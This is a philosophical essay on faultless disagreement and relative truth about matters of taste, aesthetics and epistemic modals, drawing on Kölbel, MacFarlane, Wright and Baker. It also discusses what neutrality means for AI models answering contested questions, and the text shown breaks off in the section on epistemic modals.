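# Faultless disagreement, relative truth and the neutrality of AI models

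## What faultless disagreement is

A faultless disagreement is one in which two people contradict each other and neither has made a mistake. Philosophers of language dispute whether such disagreements are possible and, if they are, what truth would have to be like. The dispute also bears on AI models, because people who disagree put the same questions to the same model, and its developer has to decide when the model should take a side.

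Anna tries a piece of liquorice and says that it is tasty. Tom tries a piece from the same bag and says that it isn't. Later Anna says that the Earth is round, and Tom says that it is flat. Tom is wrong about the Earth, and he could learn a great deal that ought to change his mind. But it is hard to name anything he has missed about the liquorice, because he knows the flavour as well as Anna does and dislikes it.

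People also behave differently in the two sorts of dispute. If two people disagree about how many others are in the room, they assume that somebody has miscounted, and they count again. Max Kölbel's 2003 paper *Faultless Disagreement* observes that nobody assumes a mistake when people disagree about whether sardines are tasty. Crispin Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, adds that "your opinion is as good as mine" does not mean "your guess is as good as mine". A guess can be right or wrong only if there is a fact to guess at, and people ordinarily think there is no fact about whether liquorice is tasty. Wright notes, however, a considerable body of empirical work in which people lean towards objective answers even on taste.

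### The definition

Kölbel's definition has two conditions:

- (a) One thinker believes a proposition, and another believes its negation.
- (b) Neither of them has made a mistake.

A proposition is what a sentence expresses on a particular occasion, and what people believe or deny. If Anna and Tom both say "I am hungry", they express two propositions, one about her and one about him. So two sentences can look contradictory even though they express compatible propositions. John MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, gives the example of one man who says "My name is John" and another who says "My name is not John". If "liquorice is tasty" were only short for "I like the taste of liquorice", Anna and Tom would disagree no more than these two men do, and condition (a) would fail.

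Condition (a) may also be too weak. Some philosophers think that a proposition, such as that Joe is sitting, can be true at two o'clock and false at three. On that view, if Anna accepts it at two and Tom rejects it at three, they meet the condition but haven't really disagreed, because they were concerned with different times. The same worry arises for taste, since the truth of each person's claim might depend on that person's own tastes.

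Kölbel claims only that faultless disagreement is possible on some subjects, so people can still make ordinary errors about them. In one of his examples, Bob thinks Grace Kelly is prettier than the actress Mai Zetterling, but only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A photograph might correct his mistake. Tom would also be at fault about the liquorice if he had tasted it just after brushing his teeth.

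### The argument that it is impossible

Kölbel then gives a short argument, with three premises, that no disagreement is faultless. The first premise is the equivalence schema, on which it is true that p if and only if p, whatever proposition "p" stands for. The second is the truth norm, on which it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. The third is classical logic, which includes the law of excluded middle (either p or not p).

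1. Anna believes that liquorice is tasty.
2. Tom believes that liquorice is not tasty.
3. Suppose that liquorice is tasty.
4. Then, by the equivalence schema, it is not true that liquorice is not tasty.
5. So Tom believes something untrue and, by the truth norm, has made a mistake.
6. Suppose instead that liquorice is not tasty.
7. Then, by the equivalence schema, it is not true that liquorice is tasty.
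8. So Anna believes something untrue and has made a mistake.
9. Liquorice either is tasty or is not, so one of them has made a mistake.

The same argument applies to any two people and any proposition, so if its premises hold, condition (b) fails whenever condition (a) is met.

A second version of the argument doesn't use excluded middle. Wright calls it the Simple Deduction and credits the reasoning to Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek, who published it in 1996. Assume that neither Anna nor Tom is mistaken. If liquorice were tasty, Tom would be mistaken, so it is not tasty. But then Anna is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption. So the assumption that neither is mistaken is false.

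### Where each view resists the argument

The main views of taste claims differ on these premises, and explaining how requires three more terms. A standard is whatever a claim must meet to count as true, such as a person's tastes or values, or a body of evidence. It need not be a set of principles. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) compares a person's taste to the metal kilogram kept at Sèvres in France, which fixed a scale of weight without stating any rule.

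The context of use is the situation in which somebody utters a sentence, including who is speaking, when and where. The context of assessment is the situation of whoever is judging the utterance. In one of MacFarlane's examples, ten-year-old Joey says that fish sticks are tasty, but at twenty he no longer likes them. If he judges his old remark at twenty, the context of use is his situation at ten and the context of assessment is his situation at twenty. An utterance has one context of use but any number of contexts of assessment, and no fact about the utterance makes one of them the right one. Everybody can accept that contexts of assessment exist, but it is controversial whether the truth of what Joey said could depend on them.

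The views then line up like this:

- Absolutists, whom Kölbel calls realists, accept the argument and deny condition (b). Either Anna or Tom is wrong about liquorice, even if nobody could ever find out which.
- Contextualists, in the ordinary form of the view, deny condition (a). The speaker's standard is part of what each of them says, so they assert different propositions and the argument never gets started.
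- Expressivists restrict the equivalence schema and the truth norm. "Liquorice is tasty" expresses a liking, and a liking is not the kind of thing that is true or false.
- Relativists such as Kölbel rewrite the truth norm. The mistake is to believe a proposition that is not true from one's own perspective, and Anna and Tom can both avoid that.
- Wright, in earlier work, gave up excluded middle for matters of taste. He could then accept the Simple Deduction and still refuse to conclude that one of the two is mistaken.

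Kölbel thinks that two of these escapes fail. An expressivist who denies that there are logical relations between attitudes avoids the conclusion that someone is mistaken, but must also give up the claim that the two people disagree. One who accepts such relations will presumably also accept that if liquorice is not tasty, it is a mistake to judge that it is. That principle is enough to rebuild the argument without the word "true". Someone who gives up excluded middle, as Wright's earlier view does, can decline to assert that either Anna or Tom is wrong, but cannot deny it when the absolutist asserts it. Wright has since concluded that neither this approach nor relativism is satisfactory. He now looks to alethic pluralism, the view that truth consists in different things in different areas of thought.

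Rewriting the truth norm also has a drawback. The philosopher Huw Price has argued that people debate, and so pool what they know, because they take a disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong, and that a community without this habit would be much worse off. Kölbel agrees, but thinks that the habit belongs only to some subjects, and that children learn which ones as they learn to talk. If a teacher is right that there are 25 chairs in the room, a pupil who denies it must be wrong. But a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will let a child call it delicious. The word still has rules. A child who called the ice cream delicious but had no inclination at all to eat it in normal conditions would be corrected.

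That seems right as a description of how people talk. It does not yet settle whose standard counts, because someone deciding what to believe is both the speaker and the assessor, so the two contexts are the same. Assessment relativists hold that the same claim can be true as assessed by one person and false as assessed by another. They disagree with contextualists only about what people should say about claims made by others, or by themselves in the past.

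### What counts as a fault

Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "mistake", which covers several failings, including holding a false belief and believing something without good reason. Two of Wright's examples show that these can occur separately or together. The short-sighted cartoon character Mr Magoo may be right that no traffic is coming although he can hardly see the road, so his belief is true but badly founded. If two diners agree to tip 12 per cent and then get different amounts, at least one of them has the wrong answer and also went wrong in reaching it, because anyone can work out the sum.

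On most questions, unlike the restaurant bill, two people can both be reasonable while one of them is wrong. In an example adapted from MacFarlane, you have strong evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and you say so. Your sister says he isn't coming, because Aunt Sally has just told her that he has broken his leg. You both have good evidence. If he stays at home, you were wrong and should take back what you said, but nobody could criticise you for having said it. Similarly, a child whose parents and teachers all say that the Earth is flat may have good reason to believe them, but the child is still wrong.

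A third failing is to break a norm of belief or assertion. MacFarlane's norm for assertion lets a speaker assert only what is true as used in, and assessed from, their current context. If the truth of taste claims depends on the assessor's standard, Anna and Tom both comply when she calls the liquorice tasty and he denies it. A flat-Earther breaks the norm, however good his reasons, because the shape of the Earth doesn't vary with anyone's standard.

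MacFarlane distinguishes a fourth sense, inaccuracy, which is close to falsehood. A belief is accurate if what the person believed is true relative to the circumstances that matter for judging it. On the view that propositions can change their truth value over time, if Anna believed at noon that it was noon, what she believed is false by one o'clock, but her belief was accurate.

Whether faultless disagreement is possible depends on what "faultless" means. If it means reasonable, faultless disagreement is common, and every theory allows it, including absolutism. If it means true, faultless disagreement is impossible, since nobody can coherently say "I disagree with you about that, but what you believe is true". Wright's main objection to assessment relativism is similar. When Anna assesses the beliefs, Tom's is false, and when Tom assesses them, Anna's is false, so each has to regard the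 other as in error. MacFarlane accepts that each must call the other's belief false, but denies that the other has therefore violated any norm. This reply works if "faultless" means violating no norm, but it doesn't make both beliefs true, and MacFarlane advises against using the phrase "faultless disagreement" at all because it is so easily misunderstood. The norm sense is still the one worth pursuing because it can distinguish the two exchanges, which reasonableness can't do, since a flat-Earther may be reasonable too.

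### Three things called neutrality

"Neutrality" is also ambiguous when people apply it to AI models. A model asked a disputed question can decline to give a view, present several views, or answer that no view is correct. The first two are ways of behaving, while the third is a claim about truth and can be false.

Writers on AI neutrality mostly mean how a model behaves. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take political neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no system can fully achieve it, and they list techniques for coming closer, four of which apply to a single answer. Refusal means giving no answer. Avoidance means giving a related fact instead, such as the ages of the pupils when somebody asks what share of the budget should go to schools. Reasonable pluralism means setting out all the reasonable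 views. Output transparency means labelling a slanted answer as slanted without changing it, which is closer to disclosure than to neutrality. A developer could use any of these techniques while being sure that the question has a correct answer.

Researchers do not even agree on which behaviour is neutral. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets editorial standards for models based on interviews with senior experts, treats refusing to engage with a perspective the user has requested as a failure of neutrality. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) allows that refusing to answer a controversial question may be a valid form of neutrality.

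*Balanced Approval* also claims that no question that depends even partly on genuinely contested values has a single objective answer. A moral absolutist would reject that, and a lasting dispute doesn't show that a question has no right answer. But the paper's case for neutrality doesn't rely on this claim. Its main argument is that neutrality keeps the trust of both sides, which could be worth having even where one side is right.

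Neutral behaviour is poor evidence that a model has no leaning. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested models on ten tasks on which people disagree. The models were often extremely neutral when they wrote answers, but not when they acted as judges.

The two exchanges show why the distinction matters. If Anna and Tom ask a model about the shape of the Earth, an example OpenAI has used in its rules for models, a refusal would be unhelpful but not false. Presenting "round" and "flat" as about equally supported by the evidence would be false balance, a risk that Fisher and colleagues acknowledge in their own pluralist technique. Telling them that neither view is correct would be an error.

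The model can safely report that some people love liquorice and others can't stand it. Adding that neither Anna nor Tom is correct is less safe, because the absolutist thinks one of them is, the ordinary contextualist thinks both may be, and the assessment relativist thinks who is correct depends on who is judging. Absolutists deny even the weaker claim that no answer is correct for everyone.

The kind of neutrality that is appropriate for an AI model depends on the kind of question. A model may have good reason to decline a question that has a correct answer, and a question may deserve a direct reply even if it has no correct answer. The first step is still to establish whether there is a correct answer, and in what sense. This applies to questions about taste, where somebody might be, the status of Pluto, the ethics of eating meat, the shape of the Earth, the 2020 American election, the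 minimum wage and offensive comments.

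## "Liquorice is tasty": theories of truth for matters of taste

Anna says liquorice is tasty, and Tom says it isn't. Philosophers have five main theories of what, if anything, makes such a claim true. The theories differ over whether Anna and Tom are arguing about the same proposition and whose tastes decide whether it is true.

Any theory of "tasty" has to fit how people use the word. MacFarlane states a rule that most speakers seem to follow: if you know first-hand how a food tastes, you call it tasty if you like the flavour and not tasty if you don't. Someone who hates espresso doesn't say he is still unsure whether it is tasty. The knowledge has to be first-hand. If a critic you trust writes that fried rattlesnake tastes just like fried chicken, which you love, it would still be odd to call rattlesnake tasty before trying it.

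### Absolutism

An absolutist thinks that "liquorice is tasty" is true, whoever says it and whoever judges it, if and only if liquorice has the property of being tasty, and that no individual's preferences affect whether it has that property. Being tasty might just mean having a flavour that pleases a normal human tongue in normal conditions. If liquorice has such a flavour, Tom is wrong about whether it is tasty, much as a colour-blind person can be wrong about which fruits are red.

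If there were a fact about what is tasty, disagreement about taste would be easy to understand, but it would be puzzling that people don't suspect a mistake when a friend dislikes their favourite food. They know that tastes differ enormously, so each of them would have to assume that their own palate happened to be the accurate one.

The absolutist could reply that people who judge badly often don't notice. Justin Kruger and David Dunning found in 1999 that students who scored in the bottom quarter on a grammar test placed themselves, on average, in the 60th percentile, and became no more modest after seeing other students' papers. MacFarlane answers with the story of Sam, who grew up on supermarket apples and joins a four-week tasting course. The instructor assures him that the course will completely change his tastes, then on the first day hands him four apples and asks which is tastiest.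 Sam answers at once. If he answered because he believed his palate tracked the facts, he would have to expect the course to make it less accurate. An absolutist could say that Sam is only giving his best guess, but then Sam ought to sound less sure.

### Contextualism

The ordinary contextualist thinks that Anna's words contain a hidden "to me". On this view, anyone who says "Liquorice is tasty" asserts that it is tasty by their own standard, and the assertion is true if and only if liquorice meets that standard. Other words, such as "local", work like this. A bar can be local to Berkeley without being local to San Diego, so what people assert when they call a bar local depends on the place they have in mind. People also sometimes say the hidden part aloud, as in "tasty for teenagers". The linguist Peter Lasersohn pointed out that they don't add qualifiers like "to me" to plainly objective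 phrases such as "five feet tall".

Contextualism explains Anna's confidence, because she is the authority on what she likes, but it leaves her and Tom with nothing to disagree about. MacFarlane tests this by comparing replies. If Anna calls a bar local and Tom lives elsewhere, he can say "I agree, but it isn't local to me." If she calls liquorice tasty, "I agree, but it's not tasty to me" sounds wrong, while "I disagree, though it may be tasty to you" sounds fine. Contextualism also has trouble explaining agreement. Two people who like raisins agree that raisins are tasty, even if each believes the other hates them, so they can't be agreeing that raisins taste good to one of them in particular, or to both.

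Some contextualists replace "to me" with "to us". Anna would then need to know what Tom likes before she could call liquorice tasty, and she would have to take it back as soon as he showed that he disliked it. Including Tom would not be enough either, because someone hiding in the bushes or watching a video of the conversation later could also disagree with her.

A subtler version borrows an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Whether it is acceptable to call France hexagonal depends on how precise people are being, and speakers can raise or lower that standard as they talk. Anna might likewise be trying to get Tom to adopt a shared standard on which liquorice counts as tasty. But two people looking at a map would soon stop arguing about whether France is hexagonal if neither would accept the other's level of precision. Anna and Tom will each go on thinking that the other is wrong, even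 if they get tired of arguing. People can also disagree without sharing a conversation. An adult who overhears ten-year-olds laughing at knock-knock jokes may think they are wrong to call the jokes funny, even if the children don't know he is there.

### Non-indexical contextualism and assessment relativism

Two further theories take the standard out of the proposition. Philosophers commonly say that a proposition is true at some possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, and false at others. Suppose that a proposition about taste is true or false only relative to a standard as well as a world. Then the proposition that liquorice is tasty, L, is true at the pair ⟨w, s⟩ if and only if liquorice is tasty by standard s in world w. Anna asserts L and Tom denies L, so they are at least talking about the same proposition.

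To work out whether Anna has spoken truly, we still need to know which standard to use. The theories give different answers:

- Non-indexical contextualism: an assertion of L is true if and only if L is true at ⟨w, s⟩, where w is the speaker's world and s is the *speaker's* standard.
- Assessment relativism: an assertion of L, as assessed by a particular person, is true if and only if L is true at ⟨w, s⟩, where w is the speaker's world and s is the *assessor's* standard.

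According to non-indexical contextualism, Anna and Tom both speak truly. In a 2016 paper on MacFarlane's book, Wright suggests that this view is close to what most people mean by relativism, since it allows for "your truth" and "my truth". The view also lets the truth of a proposition vary with who asserts it. If Tim loves stewed rhubarb and calls it delicious, and Paul hates it but says the same to please Tim, then Tim says something true and Paul says something false, although they assert the same proposition.

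MacFarlane objects that non-indexical contextualism still fails to account for the disagreement. On this theory, Tom can truly say that what Anna believes is false, but that isn't enough for the two to disagree. If the proposition that it is night changes its truth value over time, somebody who calls it false at noon doesn't disagree with somebody who accepted it eight hours earlier. The theory puts Anna and Tom in much the same position, except that they differ in tastes rather than in time.

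According to assessment relativism, Anna's claim that liquorice is tasty is true as she assesses it and false as Tom assesses it. Lasersohn's version replaces the standard with a judge, so "Liquorice is tasty" is true or false relative to a world and a person whose reactions count. MacFarlane argues that a theory is relativist only if the assessor supplies the judge or standard. Adding one is not enough, since non-indexical contextualists do that too.

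### Expressivism and hybrid theories

An expressivist in the style of A. J. Ayer offers no truth definition, because on this view Anna isn't asserting anything. She is expressing her liking for liquorice, as she could have done by licking her lips. Expressing a liking differs from saying that one has it. A guest who tells his host in a weary voice that he liked the cooking has reported a liking without expressing one.

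Expressivists can still find a disagreement in attitude, a phrase from the philosopher Charles Stevenson. If Lizzie likes Sam and Sal hates him, they can argue about him and give reasons. But Sal wouldn't answer "I like Sam" with "You're wrong", whereas people do say that in response to "Liquorice is tasty".

Expressivism has more trouble with sentences that contain "liquorice is tasty" as a part. Somebody who says "If liquorice is tasty, Tom will eat it" need not like liquorice. Yet if we add that liquorice is tasty, it follows that Tom will eat it, and the inference works only if "liquorice is tasty" means the same thing in both places. This is the Frege–Geach problem. Simon Blackburn tried to solve it by treating such conditionals as expressions of approval for certain combinations of attitudes. MacFarlane objects that it is unclear what sort of approval a cannibal would express by saying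 that if missionaries are tasty, schoolteachers are tasty. It can't be gustatory approval, because combinations of attitudes have no flavour, and it doesn't seem to be moral approval either.

Hybrid theories avoid the problem by giving "tasty" two functions. One hybrid keeps the relativist's proposition L and adds that a speaker who calls something tasty also expresses a liking for it. The proposition explains how the word works inside longer sentences, and how Anna and Tom can each believe something true by their own standards. Their disagreement is then a clash of attitudes rather than a contradiction between their beliefs. Tom can disagree without expressing disgust. If he said that liquorice isn't tasty but will do, he would still be refusing to share Anna's liking.

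But if a clash of attitudes is enough for disagreement, a contextualist can appeal to one too and doesn't need relative truth. Buekens (2011) takes this kind of approach in *Faultless Disagreement, Assertions and the Affective-Expressive Dimension of Judgments of Taste*. He thinks that someone who says "The roller coaster is fun" asserts the same thing as someone who says "I find that roller coaster fun", but also expresses enjoyment in a way that calls for other people's agreement. When two people exchange such remarks, each is trying to win the other over. Buekens thinks there is no proposition about which they could disagree and both be right, even though the exchange feels like a dispute about one.

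His explanation covers only open disputes, as he acknowledges. MacFarlane is sure that people he has never met, in China for instance, enjoy foods that disgust him. He thinks he disagrees with them about whether those foods are tasty, even though neither side is trying to persuade the other.

If Anna and Tom know each other's tastes and apply each theory correctly, they reach these verdicts:

| Theory | Does Tom deny what Anna asserts? | Who speaks truly, as Anna assesses it? | Who speaks truly, as Tom assesses it? |
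|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | Yes | Only one of them, whichever has the facts right | The same one |
| Ordinary contextualism | No | Both | Both |
| Non-indexical contextualism | Yes | Both | Both |
| Assessment relativism | Yes | Only Anna | Only Tom |
| Ayer's expressivism | No, because she asserts nothing | Neither, and neither speaks falsely | Neither, and neither speaks falsely |
| Relativist hybrid | Yes, and their attitudes clash | Only Anna | Only Tom |

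### Kinds of disagreement

Two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a proposition and the other rejects it, as the example of Joe sitting showed. MacFarlane therefore asks whether both beliefs could be accurate.

That test isn't perfect. Suppose one person accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is odd or even, and another, not thinking clearly, rejects this at midnight. The rejection cannot be accurate, yet the two people are considering different times. MacFarlane keeps the test as a working definition because he has nothing better.

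In his book, MacFarlane separates several kinds of disagreement, which differ in how much conflict they require:

- Noncotenability: Anna could not take on Tom's attitude without giving up one of her own. Likes and dislikes can conflict in this way as well as beliefs.
- Preclusion of joint satisfaction: their attitudes can't both be satisfied, as when Anna wants to eat the last piece herself and Tom wants to eat it.
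- Preclusion of joint accuracy: their beliefs can't both be accurate when the same person assesses both.
- Preclusion of joint reflexive accuracy: their beliefs can't both be accurate even when Anna assesses hers and Tom assesses his.

An ordinary contextualist can say that Anna and Tom have conflicting tastes, but not that they have conflicting beliefs about liquorice. A non-indexical contextualist can add that neither could accept the other's belief without changing their own mind.

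The assessment relativist also gets preclusion of joint accuracy. For any assessor with standard s, Anna's belief is accurate only if L is true at ⟨w, s⟩, and Tom's is accurate only if L is false there. L can't be both, so every assessor has to say at least one of the beliefs is inaccurate. Only the absolutist gets the last kind. The relativist allows Anna's belief to be accurate as she assesses it and Tom's to be accurate as he assesses it, which is why their disagreement can be faultless.

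A critic might doubt that preclusion of joint accuracy is enough for disagreement. Nobody can coherently accept both L and its negation, but it doesn't obviously follow that Anna's acceptance of L conflicts with Tom's rejection of it if each answers only to their own standard. MacFarlane's answer depends on what people owe each other when someone challenges what they have said.

### Retraction

Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, MacFarlane holds that people who assert something allow others to rely on it, and must defend it against a proper challenge or withdraw it. If Tom challenges Anna, he has excellent grounds by his standard for thinking that she is wrong, but she has an excellent defence by hers, so the dispute can go on until somebody's tastes change or they lose interest.

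This still doesn't separate assessment relativism from non-indexical contextualism. MacFarlane's norm for making assertions requires that what you say be true by your standard at the time, and Anna satisfies it on both theories. So he adds a rule for retracting assertions. As Wright sets it out, a person in context C2 must retract an assertion of p made in an earlier context C1 if p is not true as used in C1 and assessed from C2.

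Suppose that Anna loves liquorice at twenty and says it is tasty, but can't bear it at forty. Non-indexical contextualism implies that what she said at twenty was and remains true, so she can stand by it. Assessment relativism implies that it is false as she now assesses it, so she has to take it back. She need not apologise, because she was entitled to say it at the time.

MacFarlane defends the rule by considering what he would say now about the fish sticks he praised as a child. He would take back his claim that they were tasty. He wouldn't say that they were tasty then, because that would suggest their taste had changed. Nor would he say he had only meant that he liked them, because at the time he thought he was disagreeing with adults. This defence rests on his own sense of what sounds natural. Experimenters have since asked ordinary speakers similar questions, mostly about claims that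 something might be the case.

### In what sense neither is at fault

According to assessment relativism, Anna and Tom must each call the other's belief false, although neither has broken the norm for assertion. Moruzzi, in *Assertion, Belief and Disagreement*, considers the objection that someone taking part in such a dispute can't call it faultless, with the example of a quarrel about cappuccino, and rejects it. Anna can admit that L is false by Tom's standard and still assert L, because the retraction rule requires her to withdraw only what is untrue by her own.

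Many people want more from faultlessness than keeping to a norm, because keeping to one doesn't allow Anna to say that Tom is right. If an onlooker, Clara, thinks that both beliefs are true and well founded, she would seem to have to say that Anna knows that liquorice is tasty and that Tom knows that it isn't. Since nobody can know something that isn't so, Clara would be committed to the contradiction that liquorice both is and isn't tasty.

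Moruzzi replies on the relativist's behalf that the theory doesn't require a neutral standpoint from which both Anna and Tom are right. Clara can say, in the theory's terms, that L is true by Anna's standard and false by Tom's. But when she asks simply whether liquorice is tasty, she has to use her own standard.

An AI model that answers "you're both right" is no more neutral than one that answers "neither of you is correct", because absolutists and assessment relativists both have to reject the first answer.

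### Wright's manifestation challenge

Wright asks what in people's behaviour would show that truth is relative to the assessor. This would be easy to answer if ordinary speakers had a special word for views that are correct but false by the speaker's own standards, which Anna could then apply to Tom's view. But speakers have only the word "true", so the evidence has to come from how they use it.

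MacFarlane accepts that this evidence can't come from how people make assertions. Retraction looks more promising, but people also retract claims about plainly objective matters when they learn more, and then they normally conclude that their earlier evidence was misleading. If Anna takes back her praise of liquorice because her tastes have changed, a relativist has to say that nothing misled her at twenty. Wright doubts that ordinary practice shows this difference. An absolutist also expects her to retract, on the grounds that she has discovered her mistake. So retraction favours relativism over contextualism, but favours it over absolutism only if we have already rejected absolutism for some other reason.

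MacFarlane does have another reason, which is that people follow their own tastes with confidence. Sam happily names the tastiest apple even though he expects to change his mind. A relativist can explain why Sam's present tastes entitle him to make the claim now and why his later tastes will oblige him to take it back. An absolutist can explain why he will have to take it back, but has trouble explaining why he is entitled to make the claim now.

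Wright's own alternative is harder to answer. A minimalist, in his sense, describes when people may call something delicious and what would make them withdraw the claim, using only an ordinary notion of truth. Anna may call a pâté delicious if she enjoys it. She may have to withdraw the claim if she has just cleaned her teeth, if nobody else likes the pâté, or if she learns how the farmer treats the geese. In each case she could still say "I like this pâté". Wright thinks people use the more objective wording because they want tastes that are stable, shareable and morally acceptable. He asks what relative truth would explain that this description does not.

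The two accounts seem to make different predictions. If Anna finds out that nobody else likes liquorice, a minimalist expects her to have some reason to withdraw her claim. MacFarlane's rule gives her no reason to, as long as she still likes it. So how speakers react to that discovery would be better evidence for choosing between the accounts than how they react when their own tastes change, because several theories can explain the second reaction.

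### The argument from faultless disagreement

The best-known argument for relativism is that disputes about taste are real disagreements, that in some of them neither side is at fault, and that only relativism can explain both of these facts.

In *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste*, Capraru thinks that relativists, too, fail to explain the disagreement. If Tom fully understands that L is true by Anna's standard and false by his, and that this is all there is to its truth, he has no more reason to contradict her than if she had said "I like liquorice". The dispute makes sense only if he is partly unaware of what his own words mean. And if relativists can suppose that speakers are unaware of this, so can contextualists.

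On Capraru's contextualism, liquorice counts as tasty only if it is tasty by both Anna's standard and Tom's, and as not tasty only if it fails by both. Since their standards differ, Anna's claim that it is tasty and Tom's claim that it isn't are both false. They disagree because their claims can't both be true, and neither is closer to the truth. Capraru connects truth with usefulness, since people act on one another's advice about food and acting on a true assertion normally helps. If Tom shared Anna's tastes, her recommendation would be true and would help him.

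The connection with usefulness is attractive, but the theory implies that Anna speaks falsely whenever she praises liquorice to somebody who dislikes it. She ought then to take back her praise as soon as she learns that Tom dislikes liquorice, so the objection to "tasty to us" applies here too. Capraru can say that Anna doesn't realise this, but that is a lot to overlook about a word she uses every day.

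The relativist's best reply to the charge of pointlessness is that disputes about taste have a practical purpose. MacFarlane asks us to imagine people who only ever say that foods taste good to them. They would argue much less, but also put less pressure on one another to develop similar tastes. If you contradict somebody who says that skiing is fun, you may be hoping to change how they feel about it. This works because people find disagreement uncomfortable, which may be a brute fact about human psychology or have an evolutionary explanation.

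Moruzzi finds this unsatisfying because MacFarlane set out to explain disputes about taste as exchanges of challenges and reasons, but has to appeal to a feeling that has nothing to do with reasons. Treating a challenge as an invitation to try the food again might help, but it wouldn't explain disputes about cappuccino between people who have drunk it for years. Moruzzi concludes that people who believed relativism would stop arguing about taste, and even stop having opinions about it.

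The last step goes too far, because Anna can use her opinion about liquorice to decide what to buy even if nobody ever challenges it. The rest of the criticism is fair, because a relativist who doesn't want to change anybody's tastes seems to have little reason to argue.

### A speaker with no palate

People don't always judge food by their own tastes. A parent who says "This brand is really tasty" while choosing baby food is thinking of the baby's tastes. In a 2005 paper, Lasersohn calls a judgement autocentric if speakers make it from their own standpoint, and exocentric if they make it from somebody else's. Buekens also discusses an acentric perspective, in which the speaker doesn't judge by any particular person's reactions. Someone summarising a survey of theme parks might say "The roller coaster is fun" and mean only that many people think so.

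Lasersohn thinks the parent asserts the same proposition that an adult would deny after trying the food and spitting it out, and that the adult mistakenly judges it from his own standpoint. MacFarlane thinks this is one of the cases where contextualists are right. On his account, the parent means that the food tastes good to the baby, so the adult has misunderstood.

On either account, the distinction matters for a language model, which has never tasted anything. It may know a great deal about liquorice, but only from other people's descriptions. If it says "Liquorice is tasty" as its own verdict, it breaks the rule that such a verdict requires first-hand knowledge. Assessment relativism also has trouble with such a speaker, because it defines truth relative to the assessor's standard of taste, and a model may not have one. If it has none, the sentence is neither true nor false as the model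 assesses it.

The model can still judge from other people's standpoints. It can tell Tom that he would probably hate aniseed biscuits, or tell Anna which liquorice is popular with people who share her tastes. It can also estimate how many people like liquorice. These are ordinary factual claims that can be wrong, and the subjectivity of taste doesn't excuse a bad prediction.

It is less clear whether a model could disagree with Tom about liquorice at all. MacFarlane reports an example from Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, who imagine talking cats that happily drink milk with hair floating in it. People who find such milk disgusting are much less sure that they disagree with the cats than they would be with another human. If different species can fail to disagree because their palates are too different, it is hard to see how a model, which has no palate, could disagree with Tom.

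### Picasso and Matisse

Suppose Anna thinks Matisse was a better painter than Picasso, and Tom thinks the opposite. This looks less like the liquorice case, because each can give reasons. Anna can point to Matisse's colour and Tom to Picasso's range, and either might come to see something in a painting that they had missed. They may still end up disagreeing without either having made an obvious mistake.

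Baker (2014), in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, argues that relativists have trouble with disputes like this because they count too many of them as faultless. A dispute over whether Mozart was a better composer than Beethoven may well be faultless, but someone who ranks the nursery rhyme *Three Blind Mice* above Beethoven's Fifth Symphony seems to have made a mistake. Relativists who call an aesthetic judgement faultless whenever it is true by the speaker's own standard must treat the two cases alike, as long as the admirer of the nursery rhyme is sincere.

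The relativist might reply that a person's standard is what she would like if she refined her taste, rather than what she likes now. Baker thinks this leads to a dilemma. If refining a taste only means spending more time with the works, some people might still prefer the nursery rhyme. If it means acquiring a better taste, the relativist has admitted that some tastes are better than others for everyone. The difference also isn't just that few people prefer *Three Blind Mice*. Baker points out that plenty of people may prefer Justin Bieber to Beethoven, and that this doesn't make the preference look any less mistaken.

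He proposes an absolutist alternative, which borrows from David Hume. Hume described ideal critics, who have delicate taste, practice, good sense, freedom from prejudice and the ability to compare works. On Baker's view:

- An aesthetic claim is true if and only if all the ideal critics who have a view on it accept it.
- It is false if and only if all the ideal critics who have a view on it accept its negation.
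- If they are divided, it is neither true nor false.

Baker adds that it is a mistake to hold an aesthetic belief that no ideal critic holds. If ideal critics are divided over Picasso and Matisse, Anna and Tom are each permitted to hold their belief, although neither belief is true. If no ideal critic prefers *Three Blind Mice*, the person who does has made a mistake. Baker thinks this account may explain why food seems different. Ideal critics could probably disagree about a much wider range of foods than of symphonies, so far fewer judgements about food would count as mistakes.

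It is strange to keep a belief after learning that it isn't true, but Baker replies that we may have to allow this elsewhere too. Some philosophers think that claims about the future are not yet true or false, and it would be absurd to give up all our beliefs about the future. Learning that ideal critics are divided shows Anna only that her view is optional.

He also concedes that it may then be irrational for her to argue with Tom. This seems to me the weakest part of the theory, since people who love painting argue about such cases and often learn from it. Baker leaves open why anyone should care what ideal critics think.

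Still, his examples show that reasons and expertise can settle some comparisons, though not all. A model that answers every question about art by saying that beauty is in the eye of the beholder therefore treats the comparison between Beethoven and *Three Blind Mice* like a disagreement about whether liquorice is tasty. It would do better to say that Beethoven's is the greater work and explain why. If asked to compare Picasso and Matisse, it can set out what critics have admired in each.

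It is less certain whether an AI model can also have a preference of its own. The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that aesthetic judgements must rest on first-hand experience of the work. A model cannot taste liquorice, but it can process an image of a Matisse. Whether that counts as experiencing the painting is an open question.

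## "He might be in Boston": claims that depend on the speaker's evidence

You overhear Sally tell George in a coffee queue, "Joe might be in Boston right now." You saw Joe in Berkeley an hour ago, so you think her claim is false. Yet nothing Sally knew ruled out Boston, and she seems to have been entitled to say it. MacFarlane (2008) uses this case in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive* to argue that a claim's truth can depend on who is assessing it, even when nobody's tastes are involved.

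In "He might be in Boston", "might" is an epistemic modal, a word that marks something as possible, likely or certain given what is known. Other examples are "must", "can't" and "probably". Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Someone who says that it might be false means that what is known leaves the matter open, not that arithmetic could have turned out differently. The standard for such a claim is therefore a body of evidence, but it is hard to say whose.

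### Whose evidence counts?

The simplest answer is that the truth of the claim depends on what the speaker knows. When Sally says "Joe might be in Boston", her claim is true if and only if nothing she knows rules out his being there. This explains why people say "might" when they simply don't know, and why "Joe might be in Boston, but I know he isn't" sounds contradictory.

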